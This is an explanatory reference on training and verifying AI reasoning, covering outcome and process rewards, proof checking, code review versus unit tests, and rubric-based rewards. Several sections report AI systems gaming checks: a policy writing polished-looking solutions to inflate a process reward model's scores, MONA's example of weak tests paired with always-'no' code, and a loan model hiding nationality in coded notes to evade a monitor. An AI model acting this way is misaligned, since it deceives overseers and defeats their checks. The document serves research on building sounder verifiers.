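By 2025, outcome rewards had become a standard way to train reasoning models, with DeepSeek-R1 the best-known example. Step rewards had practical problems. Human labels for each step were expensive. The usual automatic substitute was to have a model continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reached the right answer. A model can recover from a bad step, so this count doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

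Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond maths. They compared outcome and process reward models, each in a *discriminative* version that outputs only a score and a *generative* version that writes out its checks before giving a score.

In maths, with human step labels, the discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model, as it had for Lightman and colleagues. Both generative models did better than either, with the generative outcome model slightly ahead. Across 14 subjects including law, health and history, the discriminative models performed about equally, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model was best overall. It was also slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 for a discriminative model.

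Lee and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. A longer solution gives a process model more chances to reject a correct step, which is the problem with "all must pass" described at the beginning of this reference. The generative process model's advantage over a majority vote shrank as a subject's average solution length rose (a correlation of −0.61), while the generative outcome model's advantage tended to grow (0.40). They also prove that, under their assumptions, a process model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error has a fixed limit.

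The step labels were also worse outside maths, because another language model wrote them. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in the maths data, the discriminative process model deteriorated quickly. The generative model was robust to the flipped labels, but in the other subjects it learned mostly from short solutions and then had to judge long ones. This happened because the researchers trained it only on written checks that agreed with the step labels, and checks of long solutions rarely agreed at every step.

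The outcome labels came from answer keys and had none of these faults. The experiment is a fair test of what a developer could realistically build in these subjects, but it doesn't show that accurate step labels would have failed.

The remaining explanation involves solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. These made up 15.3% of one maths test set. Process models did particularly badly on them, and larger process models did worse than smaller ones. Lee and colleagues describe these solutions as ones where a model recovers from its mistake. Process training usually treats every step after the first mistake as wrong, so the reward model never learns to recognize a recovery.

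But Maya's solution would also be in this group. Uesato and colleagues used the same definition, a right answer with at least one faulty step, to count failures of reasoning. Lee and colleagues mark a reward model down for rejecting such a solution. Neither the answer key nor a list of faulty steps is enough to distinguish a corrected mistake ("I made a mistake in step 1, so I'll redo it") from two errors that happen to cancel. A judge would have to read how later steps deal with earlier ones.

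The outcome models did seem to use the steps. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with those from other solutions but kept the final answer, the models' accuracy dropped sharply.

### Step checking without step labels

Training a model to judge final answers might also make it better at checking steps, if judging answers well requires checking the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called TIPS. A language model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, marks each step right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody checks the step marks.

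The reward still affects any step marks because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes everything in those with above-average reward more likely. If careful checking leads to more correct verdicts, training will favour it.

The tests scored judges from 0 to 100 on how well they found the first wrong step or recognized that there wasn't one. Training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels raised a small four-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on automatic step labels scored 78.3, and a smaller one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5. The improvement from outcome training depended on the judge writing out its thoughts. Another four-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points when it wrote its thoughts first, but only 0.7 when it gave only labels.

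Fan and colleagues use information theory to explain when this should work. The information about the steps in the model's thoughts is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before thinking) − (uncertainty from wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains when every step's correctness is known)

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally likely before the model starts thinking, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. If 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the steps almost determine the outcome, the third term might be 0.1 bits. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about which steps are correct.

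The third term is larger for AI agents that search the web or use tools. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if everything it did was reasonable, so there is no visible step to mark wrong. On agent tasks, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

A model can also learn to give good verdicts without checking the steps properly. In one older model, verdicts kept improving while step checking peaked early and then got worse. Better step checking may not help much with choosing answers. When the judge picked the best of eight solutions, training raised the share of correct picks from 72.8% to 73.3%, while a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%.

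### Step scores as a fallback

Outcome rewards don't help a model learn from a problem when all its answers are wrong. GRPO compares the responses in a group with each other, so it has no difference to use when they all score zero. This happened to a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 46% of the competition problems and 83% of a harder set.

If a group contains both right and wrong answers, *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) bases the reward on the answer key. It uses step scores only if every answer is wrong. In that case, a process reward model scores the steps, and each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first step gets 1.2, the second 0.3 and the third 0.1. The method then compares these totals with the group average.

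The table gives the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six maths benchmarks, calculated from the separate results.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer key only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Answer key, with the product when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Training this model on the product of step scores instead of the answer key failed. During training on hard problems, the process reward model's scores rose while the number of correct answers barely changed. The policy had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions that looked like good reasoning. A different process reward model, not used in training, gave these solutions an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the one used in training. This is reward hacking, and best-of-N tests may not reveal it because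 they don't change the model that writes the solutions.

Most of the recovery came from basing the reward on the answer key again. The special way of crediting steps added about one point. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of 20% and 12% for their two model sizes, but these are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains over the answer key alone were 3.0 and 1.6, and about two-thirds of the 3.0-point gain came from a single small benchmark. Using only the product of step scores lowered the larger model's score by about one point, a much smaller drop than the smaller model had.

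### Approving a step before its results are known

VeriGate gives early steps credit for what comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent this because it can teach a model to use one step to corrupt the grading of another. They call this behavior *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the model needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward.

In their coding experiment, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns one reward for tests that are valid and correct, and another for code that passes them. Suppose the task is to recognize prime numbers. The model could test only 4, 6, 8 and 9, where the correct answer is always "no", and then write a program that always answers "no". Every test is correct, and the code passes them all. But the tests include no primes, and a judge who checks them one at a time will miss that omission.

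Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this kind of trick even though each step had its own reward. It maximizes the total reward, so the easy reward in the second step also encouraged weak tests in the first. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Actual later outcomes don't affect the step's reward.

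Suppose, for illustration, that both sets of tests earn 1 for correctness. The code then earns 1 with weak tests but 0.6 with thorough ones, because some programs fail them. Ordinary training adds these rewards, so the weak tests score 2 and the thorough tests 1.6. Under MONA, an overseer might instead give the thorough tests 0.8 for future usefulness and the weak ones 0.1, so the thorough tests score 1.8 and the weak ones 1.1. The overseer only needs to see that the weak tests aren't much use, and doesn't have to foresee the trick.

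In the experiment, the model trained with MONA had lower measured rewards but wrote much better programs, according to separate high-quality tests. In a second environment, which involved loan applications, a monitor checked the model's notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to record the nationality in coded form and use it in the final decision. This is a direct problem for the safety argument for process supervision, because the written steps passed the monitor's check while carrying information it was supposed to keep out.

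The protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on observed results, because later rewards can then influence earlier steps again. MONA also does not prevent a single bad action that earns a high reward, such as telling users what they want to hear, and the model still has a reason to make its current step look more useful than it is.

Training this way also limits performance, because a model won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving one move at a time would have discouraged it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

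## Checking mathematical proofs whole or line by line

Most proofs have no final answer to compare with an answer key, so a grader has to judge the reasoning itself. Proofs are especially well suited to being judged in parts, because mathematicians already agree on how to combine the verdicts on each step. A proof is valid if every step follows from the assumptions and the earlier steps. Graders therefore don't have to weight the steps, and one false step makes the proof invalid however good the others are.

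Some faults still lie between the steps. Take this proof that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 2:

1. p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, and one of them is a multiple of 4. Their product, p² − 1, is therefore a multiple of 8.
2. If p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, then p − 1 is a multiple of 3. If p leaves a remainder of 2, then p + 1 is. So p² − 1 is a multiple of 3.
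3. A multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24, so p² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

The claim holds for 5, 7 and 11 but fails for 3, since 3² − 1 is 8. Step 2 handles its two cases correctly but omits the case where p is a multiple of 3. A checker who received the two cases separately would pass both.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 2 contains an error. Some exam graders would give credit for step 3, while stricter ones would mark it wrong because the error carries forward.

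Step 2 could instead be written as a lemma: "If p isn't a multiple of 3, then p² − 1 is." This lemma is true, so the error is now in step 3, which applies the lemma to a prime that doesn't meet its condition. To catch this, a checker has to compare the lemma's statement with its use in step 3.

The author could also change the first line to "every prime p greater than 3". Every step would then be valid, but the proof would establish a different theorem from the one requested. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 94 failed attempts by GPT-5.5 at undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs and found that 41 pursued the wrong goal or misread the problem.

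*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the strict rule for carried-forward errors. Experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of 2025 had written to recent competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Under this rule, one early mistake can make many later steps wrong, so the number of wrong steps is higher than the number of separate mistakes.

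### Strict checks on research-level proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested checkers on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that sets AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a checker also had to point to a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

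| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, strict step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The whole-proof readers caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs. The ones they missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. Sun designed the strict agent to catch such proofs. For each step, the agent writes a fuller derivation and lists which statements come from the proof, which come from outside literature and which are trivial. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise citation, and the agent must explain why the result applies.

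The agent marks a step as flawed only if it can name a specific error, which it then rechecks. A step stays open if the agent can neither verify it nor find an error in it. If five rounds in a row bring no progress, the program rejects the proof.

This puts the burden of proof on the author, which helps explain the ten catches and the three valid proofs that the agent failed to verify. Two of those proofs divided by numbers that specialists assume are positive but that could be zero under the stated conditions. The third relied on a property of certain groups that specialists also assume without saying so.

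The strict agent rejected one more invalid proof than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did, but also one more valid proof. Whether that is better depends on how many of the candidate proofs are valid. If only five in 100 are, then at the rates in the table both methods would accept about four valid proofs, but sentence-by-sentence reading would also accept nine or ten invalid ones, while the strict agent would accept no invalid ones.

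However, ten invalid proofs are too few to establish that it never accepts one. A checker that accepted 10% of invalid proofs would catch all ten about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all 21 correctly with a single whole-proof prompt, although Sun suspects that this model had seen First Proof material in training.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of what can go wrong when valid proofs are rare. GPT-5 judged 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems and accepted seven, although all 48 contained critical errors.

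Their own attempt at splitting proofs did worse overall than judging them whole. A model divided each of 429 competition proofs into steps, then judged one highlighted step at a time, and a proof passed only if every step did. Of the proofs that passed, 89% were correct, compared with 74% when the model gave one verdict on the whole proof. But only 36% of the correct proofs passed, compared with 79% under whole-proof judging. Wrong rejections of single steps probably added up, as in the earlier example of a twenty-step argument.

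A judge can also become stricter without splitting the proof. On the same proofs, a judge prompted to grade each proof as a whole, by rigorous olympiad standards, accepted only 26% of the correct proofs, and 95% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A fair test of splitting therefore has to compare judges that use roughly equal compute or are roughly equally strict.

### Reading again or reading in pieces

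Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared ways of spending a similar budget. In all of them, the program rejects a proof if any single check finds an error, a rule they call *pessimistic verification*. They tried three kinds of check:

- *Repeated reading:* the model reads the whole proof several times.
- *Fixed chunks:* each check concentrates on a few lines.
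- *Progressive halving:* one check covers the whole proof, two more cover half each, and four more cover a quarter each. The program stops after any round that finds an error.

The pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any reading finds an error, helps because a model may notice a subtle error on only some readings. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of catching it. At least one of seven independent readings will catch it 92% of the time, but a majority will catch it only 13% of the time. In tests, majority voting barely improved on a single reading. However, the pessimistic rule also rejects more valid proofs. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, seven readings will reject 30% of valid proofs.

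Progressive halving gave the best results for the computation it used on all three test sets. Checking in fixed chunks was less consistent and wasted computation on proofs whose errors were obvious from a quick read. On 300 olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini rejected about 68% of flawed proofs when it read each proof once as a whole, and 84% with progressive halving. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

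Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro use these checks to revise its own solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored 13 points out of 42 without them, 17 with repeated reading and 22 with progressive halving, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than repeated reading. Four of the five points that halving gained over repeated reading came from a single problem, so the scores are weak evidence that halving works better.

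### Rewriting a proof so that its parts stand alone

Splitting a proof by line count can separate a claim from the conditions it depends on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) first have a language model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately. It assumes that any result the module cites is true, but it must confirm that the module meets that result's conditions.

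This would expose the fault in the proof about primes. If the module for step 2 has the premise "p is a prime greater than 2", the two cases clearly don't cover every such prime. If the premise is "p isn't a multiple of 3", the module for step 3 must include a proof that p meets this condition before the result can be used there.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an AI-written solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. The solution proved that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, because the set could contain both 1 and −2. The checker had the earlier result alongside the lemma's proof and rejected the lemma.

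The rewriting can introduce new errors or quietly fix existing ones, so another check compares each module with the original. For research-level proofs, a further check tests whether the theorem in the proof matches the assigned problem. Finally, a model called the *calibrator* reads all the error reports, decides which ones are real, and looks for any errors the module checks missed.

On the Hard2Verify problems, this new method and whole-proof judging each found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors, a single run of the new method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for whole-proof judging, a difference of about three errors. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, each method missed roughly 40% of the known errors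 even after eight runs, though the new method found more of them.

Splitting alone doesn't explain these gains. When the model judged the original steps one at a time with the whole solution in view, it needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one whole-proof call. It did even worse when it saw each step without the rest of the solution. Part of this drop comes from how Hard2Verify labels errors. It counts errors carried forward from earlier steps, which a judge can't detect in an isolated step.

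Without the calibrator's own judgment, the method performed worse than ordinary whole-proof judging. Judging the rewritten proof in a single call, without separate module checks, still worked better than judging the original proof whole. The best version therefore combines a clearer text, narrow checks and a final judge that sees everything.

### Which errors matter

Even for proofs, requiring every line to pass is too simple a rule if it means rejecting a valid argument over a typo. Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first mistake often wasn't the one that invalidated the proof. A wrong sign may be harmless if no later step uses it, so a judge may need to read the rest of the proof to know how serious the error is.

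GPT-5.5 often misjudged proofs in tests by Kong and colleagues. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. Kong and colleagues suggest that catching the errors it missed required attention to the whole argument, but their breakdown of those errors only partly supports this. About two-thirds were "reasoning errors", which include miscalculations that checking a single step could find. Another 22% were structural, such as incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps, which more clearly involve how the parts fit together.

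A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the share falls to 55% when counting only rejections whose explanation agreed with the experts'.

Some apparent false rejections come from mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected, and found critical errors in nine and minor ones in another nine. Only two of GPT-5's objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for a much smaller model.

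In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely graders agree. They planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements count more heavily. Their grades were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions.

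No model reached an agreement score of 0.70 with standard grading methods, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme that divided the points among parts of the proof. Without them, the best score was 0.53. They raised agreement by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models did worse with them because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Several of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer among the strongest.

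### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof takes the decomposition of checking furthest. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a program called the *kernel* checks every inference and how the inferences fit together. A proof can't use a lemma without showing that the lemma's conditions hold, and a split into cases isn't complete until every case has a proof. The kernel would reject the argument about primes because it has no proof for multiples of 3.

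Lean users can still leave a temporary gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry". Lean's editor can show a theorem as proved even if it relies on an earlier result with such a gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals whether the theorem relies on an unfinished proof.

The Lean manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberately misleading ones, because code in a proof file can change how Lean interprets a theorem. For the strictest check, a person writes the theorem statement separately, and a tool called comparator checks whether the proof establishes exactly that statement. This still relies on Lean's logic, its kernel and comparator being sound.

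Checking a proof in Lean also relies on a person having written the right statement. If someone types "p < 2" instead of "p > 3" in the theorem about primes, Lean will accept a proof that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24, because there are no primes below 2. Every step of that proof is valid and the steps fit together, so only someone who reads the statement and knows what it was supposed to say can find the mistake.

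## Code that passes its tests and code fit to merge

Lean can check a complete proof because the theorem states exactly what the proof has to show. Few programs come with such an exact statement, so programmers write *unit tests*. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Testing a change to the program this way is a decomposed judgment with an "all must pass" rule.

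Suppose a travel website sells impossible connections, and an AI agent fixes this with a function that compares a landing time with a departure time. One test has a landing at 10:00 and a departure at 13:00, and expects "possible". Another has a landing at 14:00 and a departure at 13:00, and expects "impossible". The function passes both tests, but neither covers a connection that crosses midnight. It would also reject a landing at 23:00 followed by a departure at 01:00 the next morning.

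A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, would normally read the whole fix before deciding whether to *merge* it into the website's main code. Even though the two tests pass, the maintainer might notice the midnight problem. They might also object that the project already has a function for comparing times, that the change has no documentation, or that the code is too hard to follow.

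### Working code that nobody would merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of judgment on the same changes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, attempted the tasks without seeing the human authors' tests.

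One task was to write a function that slices text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several. The tests cover empty text, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones, but they don't check whether the documentation explains any of these cases.

The agent passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The table shows how often they found each kind of fault.

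| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, passing the tests made little difference, though four changes are too few to show much. All 15 changes had at least three of the five faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to get a change ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job, but both estimates are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects.

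METR calls its review holistic, but the reviewers answered yes or no for each of the five faults and accepted a change only if it had none. This review is also decomposed judgment with an "all must pass" rule. It caught more than the unit tests because a person read the whole change to answer each question and the questions covered more than the program's behaviour.

These projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic agent that it had spent only a few hours setting up.

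### What maintainers decided

METR's next study used real maintainers and a popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has tests that fail until someone fixes the bug, and *regression tests*, which check that the fix hasn't broken anything that worked before. These can catch some errors in how new code interacts with old, but only in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

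In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those.

METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and its passing changes are as good as the human ones. Maintainers would accept about 41% of its attempts, and dividing by 0.68 brings that back to 60%, leaving no gap. The actual gap averaged 24 percentage points with the adjustment and 35 without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

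The gap may have grown with newer models. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so this could be chance. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

The reasons for rejection changed more clearly. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than Anthropic's models. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study can't show how large the gap is for current ones. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review.

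### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

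In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work the problem didn't ask for. One problem asks for a single fix to a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues.

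A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. It said that tests in open-source projects are often too strict because developers write them to check one specific change, not every possible solution.

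OpenAI's audit is hard to reconcile with a check in METR's 2026 study. METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected change for only one. This may be partly because METR counted a rejection as wrong only if the change was fit to merge, while OpenAI counted the rejection of any change that worked. If the tests rejected more mergeable code than METR assumed, the true gap between test scores and merge rates is smaller than 24 points.

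### Writing down what maintainers want

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to predict whether a maintainer would merge a change. Maintainers write criteria for each task in advance, and programs and language models check the AI's code against them without a maintainer reading it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

Some criteria are *blockers*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so good style can't compensate for a serious bug. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

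Several of the checks address faults that ordinary tests miss or cause:

- A program runs the AI's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the bug.
- A language model adapts the reference tests to the names and error messages in the AI's code, so a solution doesn't fail for lacking something like "get_annotation".
- Another check limits which files the AI may change and by how much.
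- A language model reads the change and grades its quality against written instructions.

Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, and the AI should fix both. A test written only from the request would not check whether the second bug was fixed. The maintainer can add that fix to the criteria because they know the rest of the project.

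Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The new version separates models more clearly. Kimi K3 is about 28 points behind Opus 5.5, compared with about 10 on the previous version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, the best result in its comparison.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% reflects both how often it cleared every blocker and how much of the weighted criteria it met when it did, so it isn't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. A model that cleared every blocker in 60% of its attempts and met 82% of the weighted criteria in those would also score about 49%. Because no attempt can score above 100%, Fable 5.2 must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts. How well clearing every blocker predicts real merges depends on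 whether the maintainers thought of everything they would have objected to in a review.

### Rubrics from an agent that reads the project

Writing such criteria by hand takes a long time. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The agent explores the project's code and writes about 20 criteria for each problem, weighted from 1 to 3. They cover whether the change is small and in the right place, does what was requested, avoids cheating (such as by weakening existing tests), and should run properly. Without running the code, GPT-5 then marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is a weighted sum of these marks.

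In a test on SWE-bench Verified, two small models each wrote 16 changes per problem, and each method picked one. The table shows how often the chosen change passed the benchmark's tests.

| How the change was picked | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by the agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to the agent's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall score from GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50.2% |
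| Rubric written by the agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat the single overall score by about four points, but the comparison favored the rubric because the agent that wrote it had explored the project, while the holistic judge was given only the problem and the change. When Claude wrote the rubric without access to the project, the results fell to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B and 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder. The Qwen3-32B result is slightly below the holistic judge's, so that model's whole gain seems to come from knowledge of the project. For Qwen3-Coder, splitting the judgment may have helped by itself.

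Because the benchmark's tests decided which choices were right, this experiment couldn't measure whether the rubrics detect problems that the tests miss. So Raghavendra and colleagues also examined changes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because one part of the code passed an empty value to another part that couldn't handle it. The AI's change returned a dummy box of zero size whenever the value was missing, which prevented the crash without fixing its cause.

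GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubrics' objections to such changes as useful, most often because the change had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. These labels may be somewhat unreliable because GPT-5 had also done the original marking.

Unlike FrontierCode's rule, the weighted sum lets a change make up for missing a "must-have" criterion by meeting others. This matters less when choosing among 16 changes than it would when deciding whether to merge one.

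### In defence of tests

Tests are faster than maintainers and more consistent, giving nearly the same verdict every time. The maintainers who reviewed code for METR rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Writing FrontierCode's criteria was also slow, taking more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in its first version.

Some of the rejections were probably a matter of taste. METR's maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% ready to merge, so many of their objections must have been small. But taste alone doesn't explain the gap, because even when METR counted every AI change above that 80% mark as a success, the adjusted scores were only about half the test scores.

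The errors of the two methods also differ. One maintainer's bad mood affects a few verdicts, and averaging over many changes and reviewers reduces its effect. But a test that requires "get_annotation" rejects the same correct solutions on every run, and a missing test lets the same bug through every time. A model trained on those tests could learn to exploit what they miss.

Even experts could disagree about whether an objection is only a matter of taste. One FrontierCode task asks for a single function, LOG_WARNING, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result on screen is identical, but the change fails a blocker. If somebody later altered LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on screen.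 This is an interaction error between the current code and a possible future change, so a test of the program's current output can't detect it.

METR suggests that standards for documentation and readability could matter less if AI agents do most of the work, but it considers this somewhat unlikely because both seem useful in any large project.

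## Training a model on a checklist of criteria

The rubrics for code were used to rank finished changes. Developers can also use a rubric as the reward in reinforcement learning. This is attractive for tasks such as medical advice, where no answer key or set of tests can separate good answers from bad ones.

### From criteria to a training signal

Suppose somebody who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The rubric for this question might look like this:

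| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +10 |
| Tells the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +5 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +4 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +3 |
| Tells the person to stop taking warfarin | −8 |

The policy writes an answer, and a language-model judge says yes or no to each criterion. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate the reward as

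R = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and gₖ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An answer that gives the warning, mentions the pharmacist and lists the signs of bleeding earns (10 + 5 + 3) / 22, or 0.82. If it also tells the person to stop taking warfarin, it earns 10 / 22, or 0.45.

The training algorithm is usually GRPO. It gives each answer in a group an *advantage*, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is a group of four:

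| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: warning, pharmacist, signs of bleeding | 0.82 | +1.39 |
| B: the same as A, plus "stop taking warfarin" | 0.45 | −0.95 |
| C: warning, pharmacist | 0.68 | +0.51 |
| D: warning only | 0.45 | −0.95 |

Training then makes answers like A and C more likely and answers like B and D less likely. It discourages B and D equally, although B's advice could cause a stroke and D is only incomplete. Other ways of combining the same criteria might discourage B more than D.

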